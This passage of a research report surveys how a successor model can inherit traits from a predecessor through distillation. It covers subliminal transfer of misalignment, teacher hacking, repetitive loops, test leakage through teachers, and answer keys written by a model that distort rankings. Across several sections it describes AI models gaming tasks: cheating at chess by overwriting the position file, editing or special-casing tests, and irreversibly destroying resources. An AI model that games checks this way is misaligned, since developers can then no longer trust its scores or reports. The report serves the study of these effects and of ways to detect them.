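A developer might respond by deleting the reasoning, or by using the predecessor only for material unrelated to tests. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can pass even through unrelated material. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. The copy had never seen the instruction about owls, yet it named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before.

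The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students of a teacher with no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

Harmful behaviour passed to students in the same way. After training on insecure code, one teacher had become broadly misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers. They also had the teacher write out its reasoning on mathematics problems and kept only examples with correct answers and harmless reasoning. Students trained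 on those examples also became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

Language models could not reliably detect the hidden trait in the data, and the researchers found no sign of it when they read many of the examples themselves. They named the phenomenon *subliminal learning*. They also warned that a model that games could pass on the habit through reasoning that looks harmless, though they had not tested gaming itself.

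### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts), one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs for any inputs moves the student towards the teacher.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights. The teacher acquires its trait through one small step that lowers some loss L, for example a loss that is low for models that prefer owls:

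Δ_T = −η ∇L(θ₀)

Here ∇L(θ₀) is the direction in which L rises fastest and η is a small positive number. The student then takes a small step to match the teacher's outputs on some inputs x. If training minimises the squared difference between the outputs, the student's step is approximately

Δ_S = α · average over x of [J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ_T]

where J(x) records how much each output changes when each weight changes, and α is another small positive number. To see whether the two steps point the same way, multiply them together:

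Δ_T · Δ_S = α · average over x of |J(x) Δ_T|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's. The student's step also lowers L unless the product is zero. The student then prefers owls slightly more, even though it was not trained on L and the inputs x may be unrelated to owls.

The theorem doesn't guarantee transfer if the student and teacher start from different weights. Their outputs then differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and a weight change that encodes "owl" in one model may encode something else in another. Transfer between such models may still be possible. The theorem also covers only a single tiny training step and doesn't predict how strong a trait will be after full training.

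The first experiments fitted this account well. Training on numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. This weakens the argument of Azarbal and colleagues, who took an effect across several OpenAI models as evidence against a purely subliminal cause, because those models may have been closely related too.

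In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined the models' internal activity. A *steering vector* is a fixed pattern that researchers add to this activity to push a model's behaviour in some direction. An instruction to love an animal acts approximately like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. When the researchers reset that part of the student's activity to its original value, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. When an animal's vector had no effect on the original model, as with raccoons and giraffes, the preference did not pass to students either. The same vector has different effects in different models, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

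### A habit of cheating at chess

A preference for owls is much simpler than a habit of gaming. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the one in this report, using a chess environment in which a model plays a strong chess program and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that stores the position. They built a steering vector that made Qwen3.6-27B attempt to cheat in nearly every game, and the model won 90.6 per cent of its games.

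This teacher then wrote 100,000 number sequences, and the researchers trained three fresh copies of the same model on them. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games and won 43.2 per cent. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9 per cent. Students trained on numbers from an unsteered teacher, or from teachers steered in random directions, tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent, so training on numbers does not in itself make a model cheat. Each student's rate comes from only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher tried to cheat in at least half of theirs.

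The conditions favoured transfer. The teacher and students shared the same base model, and the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry far more information than the finished text. The researchers also created the cheating with a steering vector, which Blank and colleagues had found to pass readily from teacher to student. A real predecessor would have learned to game from rewards, and no experiment has yet tested whether such gaming passes through unrelated data.

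Two more experiments suggest that the effect isn't limited to steered teachers or general moods. In one, the team fine-tuned a teacher to count letters accurately and trained a student on its answers to unrelated requests. This student learned only from finished text, and its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.

In the other, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never did so for men's names. Similarly, a model could game only when it recognises a weak grader, and that condition might pass to a student along with the gaming. The effect was weaker when students trained on finished text instead of probabilities. It took a dataset 50 times as large, and the rate peaked at 17.0 per cent.

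*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The researchers trained students on an unsafe teacher's safe runs after removing telltale keywords. The students irreversibly destroyed a resource in 33.9 per cent of multi-step episodes, compared with 6.4 per cent for the baseline. These runs resemble real training data more than lists of numbers do. But a keyword filter is much weaker than a rule that admits only numbers, so the runs may have contained hints that a careful reader would notice.

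The training method also strongly affects how much of a teacher's preference the student picks up. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when training could change all the weights freely, and 87 per cent of the time when training could change each block of weights in only one direction. Less extreme versions of this restriction are popular and take relatively little computing power. The researchers suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than thousands of small adjustments.

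A company that fine-tunes all of a model's weights on a modest amount of data is therefore less exposed. But transfer grew with the number of distinct examples, and companies can use far more than 25,800. They mix examples from many sources, though, which may dilute the signal. Dubiński and colleagues did not establish how much transfers under production conditions.

### How far traits cross between models

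Later work has loosened the rule that teacher and student must share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small open models whose starting weights, training data and data order are known. They fine-tuned students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and counted the runs in which a student's preference was stronger than every control student's.

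| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are in percentage points of probability for the animal's name. Transfer between unrelated models succeeded far more often than chance would predict, but it was usually tiny. A few runs between different Pythia models showed large gains, up to 61.1 points. The strongest cases of this kind often needed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

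A trait can also pass between different models when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had each student continue ordinary text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, and pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities included one for the word "bear" at every position. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it between one small Pythia model and a larger one.

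Developers who filter only the text can therefore miss a trait that is fairly visible in the probabilities. Similarly, a teacher inclined to edit tests might assign a raised probability to doing so at many points in an honest solution, and a student trained on the probabilities would learn from it each time. Tang and colleagues studied only preferences for things such as animals and colours, so applying their result to test editing is an inference.

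Hidden preferences also pass between different models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), teachers with a hidden preference for a person, country or religion answered everyday requests, and the researchers filtered out references to the subject. The preference still passed to the student in nearly all combinations of two teacher models and four student models from different families. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work that found subtle traces of the preference in these answers, which people and language models could often identify by reading the text. Some of this transfer therefore happens through meaning that the filter missed.

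These results support a weaker version of the original rule. Meaningless patterns pass strongly between copies of one model and weakly between unrelated models, but any meaning left in the data can pass to any model able to understand it, so retraining a different base model on the same data is a useful but imperfect control.

This makes the puzzle experiment look less reassuring. Its teacher came from OpenAI and its student from Alibaba, so deleting the cheats may have worked partly because little besides the visible cheating could pass between them.

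### Copying the teacher's mistakes

A teacher needs no hidden trait to mislead a student. Every teacher makes some errors, and a student that imitates it closely enough will learn them. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, define *teacher hacking* as training in which the student gets closer to the teacher while getting further from the truth:

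distance(student, teacher) falls while distance(student, truth) rises

The second distance is normally impossible to measure, so the researchers used a third model, the *oracle*, to stand for the truth. In their main experiment, an oracle with 3 billion parameters summarized 25,000 news articles. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million both learned from these summaries. The student then learned from the teacher alone, on 200,000 articles.

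As the student trained for 50 passes on a fixed set of the teacher's summaries, its distance from the oracle first fell and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. The researchers measured both distances on articles kept out of training, so this differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well only on examples it has seen. A developer who judged the student by its agreement with the teacher would have seen steady progress even after the student began to get worse.

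The problem disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote fresh summaries for each pass. Stopping after one to three passes also prevented it.

The variety of prompts also mattered. The researchers used half or a fifth as many prompts, with two or five answers to each, so the number of examples stayed the same. The student agreed with the teacher about as much as before but ended further from the oracle. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they give the student less to learn about the task and more chance to learn the teacher's peculiarities. Keeping every prompt and adding a second and third answer to each reduced the problem.

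One warning sign was also visible without an oracle. With fresh data, the distance between student and teacher followed a straight line on logarithmic scales, but with fixed data it departed from that line at about the point where hacking began.

These were small models of an older design, and the "truth" was another model's output. The teacher's errors were ordinary errors, not gaming. But if a teacher sometimes games its tasks, a score based on the student's agreement with it will count a copied shortcut as a success.

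### When the teacher scores the student's own writing

*On-policy distillation*, now common in training leading open models, is based on fresh data from the student. The student writes an answer, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. Training then raises the student's probability for tokens to which the teacher assigned a higher probability than the student did, and lowers it for the others. Tiapkin and colleagues found this method safe in their experiments, but two studies from 2026 describe ways it fails.

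The teacher judges each token based on what the student has already written, so the student can influence the judgment. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when students were trained on mathematics problems, the share of their answers containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8 to 48.4 per cent during training. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

The arithmetic explains why. The penalty for each token is

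penalty = log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

After a sentence has appeared many times, the student and the teacher both assign a probability close to 1 to its appearing again, so the penalty for differing from the teacher is close to zero. In a controlled test, 16 repetitions cut the measured difference between the two models by a factor of 63. When the researchers gave the teacher the beginning of a student's loop, it continued the loop in 93 per cent of cases. The student therefore agreed almost perfectly with the teacher while giving useless answers. This is also a form of gaming, in which the teacher's agreement is the proxy score.

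Yu and colleagues' remedy is to train only on the places where teacher and student differ most. In the setting with the worst mismatch, this raised accuracy from about 7 to about 20 per cent and made answers much shorter.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* that some teachers favour bad answers even before training begins. They ranked an untrained student's answers by how much the teacher preferred them. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, the top tenth were long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. With another pair, in which JustRL-1.5B was the teacher, the preferred answers were shorter and more often correct.

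Training amplified whatever the teacher preferred:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers cut off at the length limit, after | Severely repetitive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student of JustRL-1.5B | 20.9% | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Student of Qwen3-4B | 0.2% | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Inspecting the teacher's own work would not have revealed the problem. When Qwen3-4B solved the problems itself, only 2.1 per cent of its answers reached the limit and none were severely repetitive. The training curves looked equally smooth in both cases, and even the failing student's accuracy rose slightly.

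Cui and colleagues kept the same teacher and excluded from training any answers that hit the length limit. Average accuracy across four sets of competition problems rose from 10.16 to 13.24 per cent, even though only about a tenth of the answers remained in training. Starting from a student that had already learned from well-formed examples gave a higher average, 16.38 per cent, partly because that student was stronger to begin with.

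When distillation succeeded, the original student could, given enough attempts, solve every problem that the trained students solved. Like reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation seems mainly to change how often a student does things it already does. If that holds for gaming, a student that occasionally edits tests could learn to do it often from a teacher that assigns the edit a fairly high probability. Both studies used mathematics problems and looked for loops and excessive length, so neither shows whether test editing would spread.

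### Which conditions each route requires

| What passes to the student | What the training must include | How the models must be related | What reduced it in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of considering workarounds | Written reasoning, produced under an instruction that training then leaves out | No shared base model needed, as far as the tests show; hacking rose only in students that seldom hacked before | Discouraging gaming when the teacher writes, and permitting it in training |
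| A trait hidden in unrelated output | Many examples, or the teacher's probabilities | Strong for copies of one base model, usually weak otherwise | A different base model; unrestricted training on a modest amount of data |
| The teacher's ordinary errors | Many passes over a fixed and narrow set of examples | Any student with an imperfect teacher | Fresh answers, varied prompts, few passes |
| Loops and other text that the teacher overrates | The student's own writing, scored token by token | Only some pairs; the student must already produce such text now and then | Excluding cut-off answers; fine-tuning on good examples first |

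A company avoids most of this if it builds the successor on a new base model, trains on the predecessor's examples for only one or two passes, and screens the reasoning. But a company may instead train several specialist models and then combine them by distillation, as DeepSeek does. If the specialists and the final model start from the same base model, and the final model learns from the specialists' probabilities, this method meets the main conditions under which a habit of cheating at chess passed from one model to another through strings of numbers.

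## Test answers that reach a student through its teacher

A student can also pick up the answers to a test from its teacher. Developers usually guard against *test leakage*, or contamination, by searching a model's training data for runs of words from the test. But suppose a company trained an older model on a science test, and now trains a new model on the older one's answers to medical questions. The new model's data contains no science questions, so the search finds nothing. The new model may still score higher on the science test than its ability warrants.

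The older model's own score counts as gaming because it comes from memory, and the test is supposed to measure scientific reasoning. This can happen unintentionally, since few developers publish all their training data.

### A two-layer model that nearly matched o1

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, were the first to demonstrate this on the benchmarks that developers use to compare language models. Mansurov and colleagues published the work at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They named its three stages after those of money laundering:

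1. *Placement.* They trained a teacher on the test itself. The main test was GPQA Diamond, 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
2. *Layering.* The teacher scored the answer options for 20,000 questions from another dataset, either medical exam questions or reading comprehension. A student that never saw the test learned from these scores.
3. *Integration.* They gave the student the test.

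During layering, the student could learn from two things at once:

student's loss = (1 − α) × error against the correct answers + α × error against the teacher's scores

For the main results the researchers set α to 1, so the student ignored the correct medical answers and only copied the teacher.

The smallest student was a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, with 2 layers instead of the usual 12. After ordinary training on the medical questions, it scored 25.76 per cent on GPQA, about the same as guessing among four options. After copying a two-layer teacher that had been trained on the test, it averaged 73.94 per cent over three runs, with a best of 74.75. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 77.30 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 50.60. When the student copied the teacher on reading comprehension questions instead of medical ones, it still scored 69.16 per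 cent.

Several controls suggest that the student's gains came from the teacher. With α at 0, the student learned only from the correct answers and stayed at 25.76 per cent, but with α at 0.1 it reached 48.48. The content of the medical questions mattered little. When the researchers replaced the answer options with random characters, the student scored 56.57 per cent, and when every option was the same string of a's, it scored 50.00. They also had each student teach a new one. After five successive distillations, the last student still scored 72.22 per cent with α at 1 and 54.04 with α at 0.6.

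The likely explanation, much the same as for subliminal learning, is that memorising the test also shifts the teacher's scores for medical questions, and that a student copying those scores moves towards the teacher's answers on the test. *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* supports this with simpler networks. Its teachers memorised random data, which contain no general pattern to learn, and their students did better than chance on memorised items that the students had never seen. A close match between the models seems to help here too, as the two-layer BERT student scored only 59.39 per cent when its teacher had 12 layers.

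The student's small size makes the result easier to interpret. A large model that gained 48 points might have learned some science through distillation, but a two-layer BERT cannot work out graduate-level physics, so practically all of its gain is inflation. Its score alone doesn't distinguish it from a capable model that did well without the test answers. A high GPQA score is therefore good evidence of ability only if one also knows what the model's teachers trained on.

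Newer models scored lower and may have gained less. A student based on Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, reached 39.39 per cent. The comparison had no Llama student with a clean teacher, so it doesn't show how much that score was inflated.

A similar leak had already appeared in research on search engines. Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney (2024), in *Training on the Test Model*, trained teachers to rank documents and found that students could benefit even when test material made up less than 0.1 per cent of a teacher's examples. On a test of Covid-19 searches, one student scored 0.718 for the quality of its top ten results, while the same kind of student with a clean teacher scored 0.604. The first student had learned only from the order in which its teacher ranked documents, so this kind of leak can happen without access to the teacher's scores. On another measure of the same rankings, that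 student scored 0.091, compared with 0.163 for the student with the clean teacher, which suggests that it had not become better at searching in general.

### When distillation removes most of the leak

*Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* (Luo, Vázquez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. On eight text classification benchmarks, distillation usually removed most of the benefit of having seen the test.

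For each benchmark they trained two BERT teachers. One learned from the ordinary training set, and the other from a version in which the whole test set replaced an equal number of training examples. Each teacher then taught a student, DistilBERT, using only the ordinary training set. The difference between the two students' scores is the leak through the teacher. For comparison, the researchers also trained DistilBERT directly on each version of the data. A summary of *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* gives the gains in percentage points:

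| Benchmark | Gain from training on the test | Gain through the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (topics of forum posts) | 11.91 | 1.42 |
| AG News (topics of news items) | 6.7 | 0.65 |
| Tweet sentiment | 25.66 | 3.25 |
| Banking77 (bank customers' requests) | about 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Emotion (feelings expressed in short texts) | 4.89 | 0.7 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 13.3 | 0.6 |
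| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 13.1 | 5.8 |

On six of the eight benchmarks, the student gained at most about a seventh of what direct training on the test gave. Luo and colleagues call the gains through the teacher statistically insignificant in all but two cases, but the summary marks five as significant, so the sizes of the gains are a more reliable guide than their significance. A stronger teacher made little difference. Llama-3.2-1B gained 25.8 points on tweet sentiment from seeing the test, but its student gained only 1.91.

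The two kinds of leak also helped with different test questions. The correlation between their effects on individual questions was never higher than 0.32. If a leak through the teacher were just a weaker form of direct leakage, both should help most on the same questions.

Luo and colleagues suspected that a teacher's leak matters more when the training examples differ from the test. To check, they sorted the training examples for Emotion and Rotten Tomatoes by how close in meaning they were to test items of the same category, divided them into five equal groups, and repeated the experiment within each group. For Emotion, the student's gain rose from 5.9 points with the most similar examples to 8.2 with the least similar, while the gain from training directly on the test stayed about the same.

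Even with the examples most like the test, the gain was 5.9 points, about eight times the gain with the full training set. Each group had a fifth of the original examples, and this time the researchers added the test to the teacher's data instead of replacing examples with it, so the test made up a much larger share of what the teacher learned from. A shortage of clean training data may matter more than how much that data differs from the test.

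### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the students were trained on. Luo and colleagues' students learned to classify film reviews by training on other film reviews. They could do this well without any leak, so the teacher's knowledge of the test could add little. The two-layer BERT trained on medical questions, which did not improve its GPQA score, so only the teacher could raise it.

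*Data Laundering* used a student that was cut down from a larger model and scored near chance. The student was certainly unlike anything a company would release, but it gained 48 points on a 198-question test, where luck typically moves a score by about three points. The effect is therefore not in doubt, contrary to the summary's criticism that using such a student makes the results hard to tell from noise.

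Luo and colleagues found more leakage when the training data were less like the test, but Mansurov and colleagues found the opposite. Their medical questions resembled GPQA more than their reading exercises did, with 47 closely related pairs of questions against 2, and also leaked more of the test. The results may differ because a competent student gets worse as its training data move away from the test, which leaves more room for the leak to help. Mansurov and colleagues' two-layer BERT was at chance with either dataset, so only the strength of the teacher's signal mattered.

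"Decontamination" is also too strong a word when the goal is to rank models. A leak of one to three points is small compared with the effect of direct training on the test, but it can decide which of two similar models scores higher.

### Evidence from generative models

Both studies used models that choose among fixed options, whereas developers mostly distil models that write text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) studied text-writing models in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, using Qwen and Gemma models of up to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned teachers on GPQA's main set, which includes the Diamond questions. Students then learned from a teacher's number sequences or its replies to everyday requests, either as finished text or as probabilities.

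The students began close to chance on GPQA Diamond, at 24 to 29 per cent. Training on finished text raised their scores by an average of 3.17 points with numbers and 4.81 with everyday replies. Distillation in general may explain part of this gain, so the researchers also trained one student, Qwen3-0.6B, with a clean teacher. The student whose teacher had seen the test scored higher by 1.52 points with numbers (three of the 198 questions) and by 5.05 points with everyday replies (ten questions). Fifteen of the 16 GPQA comparisons with the original models showed a gain, but these comparisons are not independent, because each student's four results share one starting score. If that score was unluckily low, all four would look like gains.

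The stronger evidence comes from ARC-Challenge, a school science test with more than a thousand questions. The teacher had studied only the official training questions, which is legitimate. Qwen3-0.6B scored 8.87 points higher after learning from this teacher's numbers than after learning from a clean teacher's. Knowledge that helps on a test can therefore pass between closely related models through unrelated text. On GPQA, a small leak through everyday replies is plausible, but a leak through numbers remains unproven.

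No such experiment has tested a model close in size to the leading ones. The 48-point gain probably doesn't carry over to them, because large models have abilities of their own and learn from many sources. But the reassuring results for film reviews and news items may not carry over either. Developers often distil on broad data that look nothing like the tests they later report, and Luo and colleagues expect more leakage under those conditions.

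### How GPQA got into Soofi's training data

In the best-documented recent case, an older model instead reworded the test. Soofi S is a German–English model with about 32 billion parameters, built by a publicly funded German consortium. In July 2026 the consortium withdrew the model's GPQA scores in a revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026).

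The training data included QA-base, a collection of reworded training questions from 25 benchmarks in English and German. Most benchmarks are split into parts with labels such as "train" and "test". GPQA has only test questions, but on the website Hugging Face they have the default label "train". The program that assembled QA-base selected questions by label, so it included GPQA's test questions.

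The report describes the leaked items as paraphrased and "machine-generated", and the German versions as machine translations, but its disclosure doesn't name the models that wrote them. Those models had not gamed anything, and the mistake was the choice of data. But their rewording gave the successor the content of the test in words that a simple search could miss.

Nobody had verified that the part labelled "train" was for training. The consortium also tracked benchmark scores during training, and a sudden jump might have prompted questions, but GPQA Diamond rose gradually, from 32.3 to 43.4 per cent. Over the same period the model gained 18.3 points on a programming test and 9.0 on a set of science and mathematics questions, so the rise on GPQA looked ordinary. Droste and colleagues say they never regarded this monitoring as a defence against leakage. People outside the consortium found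 the problem shortly after the release by reading the published dataset.

There is no version of the model trained without the GPQA items, so the leak's share of the 11-point rise is unknown. QA-base made up only about 0.05 per cent of the data for that phase, and some of the improvement may well be real.

The consortium removed the GPQA scores, recalculated the averages for every model in its comparison and published a corrected dataset. It also found test items from three other benchmarks, none of which it had used for evaluation. In future it will check each dataset against a list of approved parts, which deals with the cause directly. It will also search its training data for word sequences from its tests, which would catch copied questions but could easily miss paraphrases like the ones that caused the problem.

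The corrections did not change the model, and the consortium warns against treating third-party scores for Soofi S on the four benchmarks as evidence of ability. A developer who now distils from Soofi S is using a teacher that was exposed to GPQA.

### Checks that do not depend on matching words

A careful reader could find the test in Soofi's data because it was only paraphrased. Data laundering leaves no form of the test in the student's data, so no search of that data can find it. An evaluator has to examine the teacher's training data or test the student in another way.

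One option is to reword the test. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes a check that needs no access to training data:

leak estimate = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on reworded ones) − the same difference for a clean model

For models that had deliberately trained on test questions, the estimate averaged 18.7 percentage points. For models that had trained only on the legitimate training set, it was −1.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. The subtraction is essential because rewording can make questions harder for all models. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the right ending for a passage, even clean models did about 21 points worse on the reworded questions for this reason.

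This check might not catch every indirect leak. A model trained on paraphrases, like Soofi S, could do well on both versions, which would shrink the difference. A student that copied its teacher's general tendencies might also keep some of its advantage on reworded questions. The most direct control is to train a second student with a teacher known to be clean, as Luo and colleagues did, but this is expensive for a large model and impossible if no clean teacher of similar ability exists.

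Mansurov and colleagues recommend teachers whose training data are public, and private tests whose answers the organisers never release. But outsiders cannot find and correct errors in a private test, as they did with the widely used MMLU test. A test also stays private only if nobody sends its questions to a hosted model whose operator might train on them. Mansurov and colleagues cite a review which found that about 42 per cent of the papers it examined had exposed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the course of ordinary research.

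## Labels and reference answers written by an older model

A test can mislead even if no answers leak, because the answer key may contain mistakes. If an older model wrote the key, those mistakes can lower a new model's score more the more that model has improved.

### How the better model comes second

Suppose a test of 100 yes/no questions uses the predecessor's own answers as the key. The predecessor is right on 80. Successor A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and successor B on the same 80 and 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95.

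Under the predecessor's answer key, A and B both get credit for the 80 questions that all three models answer correctly. A loses credit for the 5 questions it gets right and the predecessor got wrong. But it gains credit for the 15 it gets wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer and the predecessor gave it too. A therefore scores 95. B corrects the predecessor on 15 questions and repeats its error on 5, so it scores 85. B ranks below A even though it answers more questions correctly, and an exact copy of the predecessor would score 100.

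Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove the general result as their Proposition 1. Suppose one model's yes/no answers serve as the key, and every model under test is right wherever that model is right. Then the key ranks the tested models in exactly the reverse of their true order. The proof comes down to one line:

score with the predecessor's key = 1 − (true score − predecessor's true score)

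Real successors also get some questions wrong that the predecessor got right. On a yes/no test scored against the predecessor's answers, a successor loses a point for every answer that differs, whether the new answer is right or wrong, so the score measures how closely a model resembles the predecessor. The condition in the proposition is still fairly realistic, since earlier research cited by Dorner and colleagues found that a better classifier is mostly right wherever a worse one is.

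If questions have four options, two models can give different wrong answers, which reduces the effect. Suppose A and B choose the predecessor's wrong answer on 60 per cent of the questions they get wrong. A then scores 80 + 9 = 89 and B scores 80 + 3 = 83, so the order is still wrong. On average, it stays wrong at any rate of shared mistakes above zero, provided the rate is the same for both models.

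Dorner and colleagues illustrated the reversal on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used GPT-4's answers, which are 84 per cent correct, to mark Claude Sonnet and fictitious better versions of it, made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. In a more realistic test, they marked ten leading models against the answers of Llama-3 70B, which is right 79 per cent of the time. The ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

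### Why an accurate key is not enough

Dorner and colleagues call the average error in a model's score its *judge bias*. Let *b* be the model's true score, *p* the chance that a correct answer gets credit, and *q* the chance that a wrong answer gets none. Then

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p) b

Judge bias is the expected value of inflation, which equals the share of answers that are wrong but get credit minus the share that are correct but get none. In the example, it is 15 − 5 = +10 points for A and 5 − 15 = −10 points for B. A bias of +10 for both would not have changed the ranking.

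Developers often defend a model-written key by reporting how often it agrees with human experts. In the example, the key agrees with the truth on 80 per cent of questions whichever successor takes the test, so this figure does not reveal the reversal. Dorner and colleagues show that if marking with the key agrees with correct marking at a rate *r*, the judge bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, one can trust the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 32 points at 84 per cent agreement. Leading models often differ by a point or two, so *r* would need to exceed 99 per cent to rank them reliably.

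Those are worst cases, and they depend on which questions the key gets wrong. Suppose that the key has the same number of errors, 20 in 100, but they fall at random and have nothing to do with what any model finds hard. The expected score on yes/no questions is then

0.2 + 0.6 × true score

This always rises with the true score, so the order is right on average:

| | True score | Score with the predecessor's key | Average score with 20 random errors in the key |
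|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the predecessor | 80 | 100 | 68 |
| Successor A | 85 | 95 | 71 |
| Successor B | 95 | 85 | 77 |

Random errors shrink the gap between A and B from ten points to six, so the test needs more questions to tell them apart. Adding questions solves that problem, but with the predecessor's key it only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Dorner and colleagues marked MMLU with a simulated key that was right only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise chose a wrong option at random. It preserved the ranking almost perfectly, so it was a better key for ranking models than Llama-3 70B's answers.

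A shortcut is the worst kind of error to have in a key, because a successor can learn it. For example, each of the 100 questions might ask whether a program does what its instructions say, and the predecessor might answer yes whenever the program passes its visible tests. If 20 of the programs pass by special-casing those tests, the key is wrong about those 20. A successor that learned the same shortcut from the predecessor's output would then score 100, while one that read the code and answered every question correctly would score 80. No published experiment seems to have tested a key written by a model known to game, so this case is an inference from the arithmetic. However, the experiments in the previous sections show that students do pick up shortcuts from their teachers.

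Shared errors are also harder to find. Reviewers often check a key by rechecking the questions where a new model disagrees with it. If they do this for A alone, they correct the 5 answers that A got right and the key got wrong, and A's score rises from 95 to 100, even further from the truth. If they do it for both models, and A's 5 questions are among B's 15, A scores 90 and B scores 100. The order is now correct, but both scores are 5 points too high because nobody has rechecked the questions that all three models get wrong.

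### How often models make the same mistakes

The harm therefore depends on how much models' errors overlap. The largest study of this, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 models. It measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

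Pairs of models from the same company, of similar size or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public link between them.

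Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for all the others, as in the worked example. Each key inflated the scores of models weaker than the one that produced it and lowered the scores of stronger ones. The inflation was often larger for models from the same company as the one that produced the key, a separate problem that the next section covers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a more refined measure of similarity, *CAPA* (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

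CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

- *Observed agreement* is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to its own probabilities. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, then averages over questions. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement.
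- *Chance agreement* has two parts. The first is the probability that both models are right, if they are independent. The second is the probability that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option, if they choose among the wrong options evenly.

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, a negative value means that they agree less often, and the maximum is 1. In the worked example, A agrees with the predecessor on 95 per cent of questions. Chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, so A's CAPA is 0.24 / 0.29, or about 0.83. B's CAPA is about 0.35. A developer could compute both values and see that A, which has the high score, is also unusually similar to the predecessor, which wrote the answer key. The developer would need correct answers to compute chance agreement, because it depends on accuracy, but not to compute observed agreement.

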